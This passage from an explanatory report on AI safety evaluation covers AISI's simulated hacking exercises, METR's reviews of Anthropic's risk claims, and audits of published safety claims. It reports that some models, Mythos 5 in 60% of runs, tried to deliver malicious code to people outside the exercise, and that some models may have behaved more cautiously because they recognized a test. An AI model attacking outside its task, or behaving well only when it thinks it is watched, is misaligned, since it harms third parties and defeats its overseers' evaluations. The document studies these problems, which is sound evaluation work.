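To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It ran each exercise two to five times per model.

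| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
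| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate does not always mean good judgment. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it found no workable way to do so, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack more. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text length before finishing. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the replies it received were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the original incident for a similar reason.

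Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized a test. Both explanations could be true, though XenoSpectrum presents them as a disagreement. If the models did recognize a test, less of the improvement may carry over to ordinary use.

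Some evidence supports AISI's doubt. Mythos 5 wrote about possibly being in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but identified the test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards. The newer Claude models that attacked less did both much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think, from reading Opus 5.5's transcripts, that such suspicion may explain part of its improvement.

The runs in which a model suspected nothing are more informative. Suppose a newer model never attacked in 300 runs and wrote that it suspected a test in 80% of them. That leaves 60 runs without written suspicion. A model as aggressive as Mythos 5 would have attacked in about 36 of those, so zero attacks would be strong evidence of a real difference between the models. But the newer model might have suspected a test in those runs too without writing it down.

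Only an experiment that changes the suspicion itself would settle this. Anthropic could subtract the direction for "this is a test" from the newer models' activations, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the attacks return. If the attacks did not return, better training would be the more likely explanation. Anthropic could also train two copies of one model, one without the new alignment training, and compare their attack rates at similar levels of suspicion. AISI would have needed more access than it had to run either experiment. More realistic exercises, which AISI is working on, would help outsiders answer part of the question.

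### METR's review of a claim about catastrophic risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers much more than one incident. It claims that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, explains several parts of the argument. The list below gives the main kinds of evidence and notes where Anthropic relied on reading a model's reasoning or activations.

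- Tests of covert abilities, such as keeping secrets or reasoning without writing it down. These help show how far anyone can rely on written reasoning.
- Experience with earlier models, which had shown no warning signs of dangerous hidden goals. In April, Anthropic also cited a "limited amount" of work on recent models' internals (activations).
- Attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, to see how easily it happens.
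- Checks of the training tasks and training data for anything that rewards misconduct.
- An alignment assessment of the finished models.
- Monitoring and security measures inside the company (reasoning, which the automated monitor reads along with the model's actions).

Explanation tools provide only part of the evidence. In August, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the alignment assessment in the same way it weakens AISI's comparison of old and new models.

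Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's verdict on October 20. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

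It may seem odd to accept a conclusion and reject much of the argument for it. In the April report, Anthropic explains that a model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and also succeeds:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose the chance of an attempt could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, but the models are so limited that only one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. The risk is then between one in a million and one in 20,000, which is low either way. If more capable models succeeded 10% of the time, the same uncertainty would give a risk between one in 1,000 and one in 20. The conclusion would then depend on the evidence about how the models decide, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

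METR's agreement therefore verifies very little about the models' goals or reasoning. The headline "Outside evaluator agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate, but readers could easily take it as support for the alignment evidence.

### What confidential access adds

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contains material missing from the public version. Some of the withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and could not have known it.

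METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims before. In a 2025 pilot, it saw redacted and unredacted drafts and got further evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a claim about risks from AI that automates research, and in November it published another on the same subject, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

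| Published in 2026 | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Additional non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October | Low risk from misalignment | The internal risk report only | Probably right, but the evidence was far from adequate |
| November | Low risk from automated research as of July 15 | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Right, but the models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

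The reviews cover different claims, so the table can't show whether more access makes METR more or less critical. But in every case METR's view differed from the company's in some important respect.

As a condition of confidential access, Anthropic could redact any part of the October review or veto its publication. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that only minor wording and some points of method changed, not the conclusions. The published criticism suggests that the company did not use its veto to protect its image. Vetoing other reviews could still distort the overall picture, because readers would see only the ones that Anthropic allowed.

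The terms were better in November. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers could therefore learn that something important was missing, though not what it was.

METR's investigation of the four earlier incidents has broader terms than the October review. Anthropic agreed to an initial period of eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This access allows METR to look for similar behavior that Anthropic didn't report and to compare Anthropic's public account with what its researchers thought at the time.

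### What the public can check

Most readers have only the published reports. Two audits have measured how much support such documents offer, and their criteria differ.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate a claim using only the information released with it. The audit scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to what the developer had used to run the test. With so few claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%, assuming they were a random sample.

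In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated how well 412 claims were supported, using a three-point scale based on OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards, which are developers' descriptions of their models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests language models. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 41.8% were in between, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, only 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

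The two percentages do not conflict. A developer can support a claim with a detailed account of a test that nobody outside the company can repeat. Such a claim might score high on Mahule's scale and low on Chaudhury's.

AISI's claim that Mythos 5 attacked in every run despite 16 clarifications is unusually precise. Järviniemi and colleagues give the number of runs, define what counts as an attack, and print the edited summary with some redactions. An outsider could use the same design on another model, but repeating it on Mythos 5 would require the access AISI had. The claim that the risk is low is much harder to check, because it combines many judgments and some of the evidence is secret.

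### Does anyone understand the system?

A well-supported safety document may not show that the people who rely on it understand the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that such documents used to show this, because writing a good safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, took so much work that its writers had to understand the system. They think this may no longer hold, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can now write coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

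A convincing safety case would then be weaker evidence than it used to be that its authors understand the argument. Its claims could still be true, but people who don't understand the argument are less likely to notice when a new result, such as AISI's replays, undermines one of its assumptions.

Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers state what they understand about the decision, how they have framed it, the system in its setting, and the case for the system's safety. For each of these, they would have to show that they can explain it, reason with it, make predictions, challenge it, and revise it. They would also record what they do not understand and whether that matters. For example, someone approving Mythos 5 might have been asked to predict whether the model would stop an attack after learning that its target was a real person.

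The researchers tried the method on the case of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that the method could be applied and that applying it improved the safety argument. They have not yet given the tests to real decision-makers, so nobody knows how many would pass.
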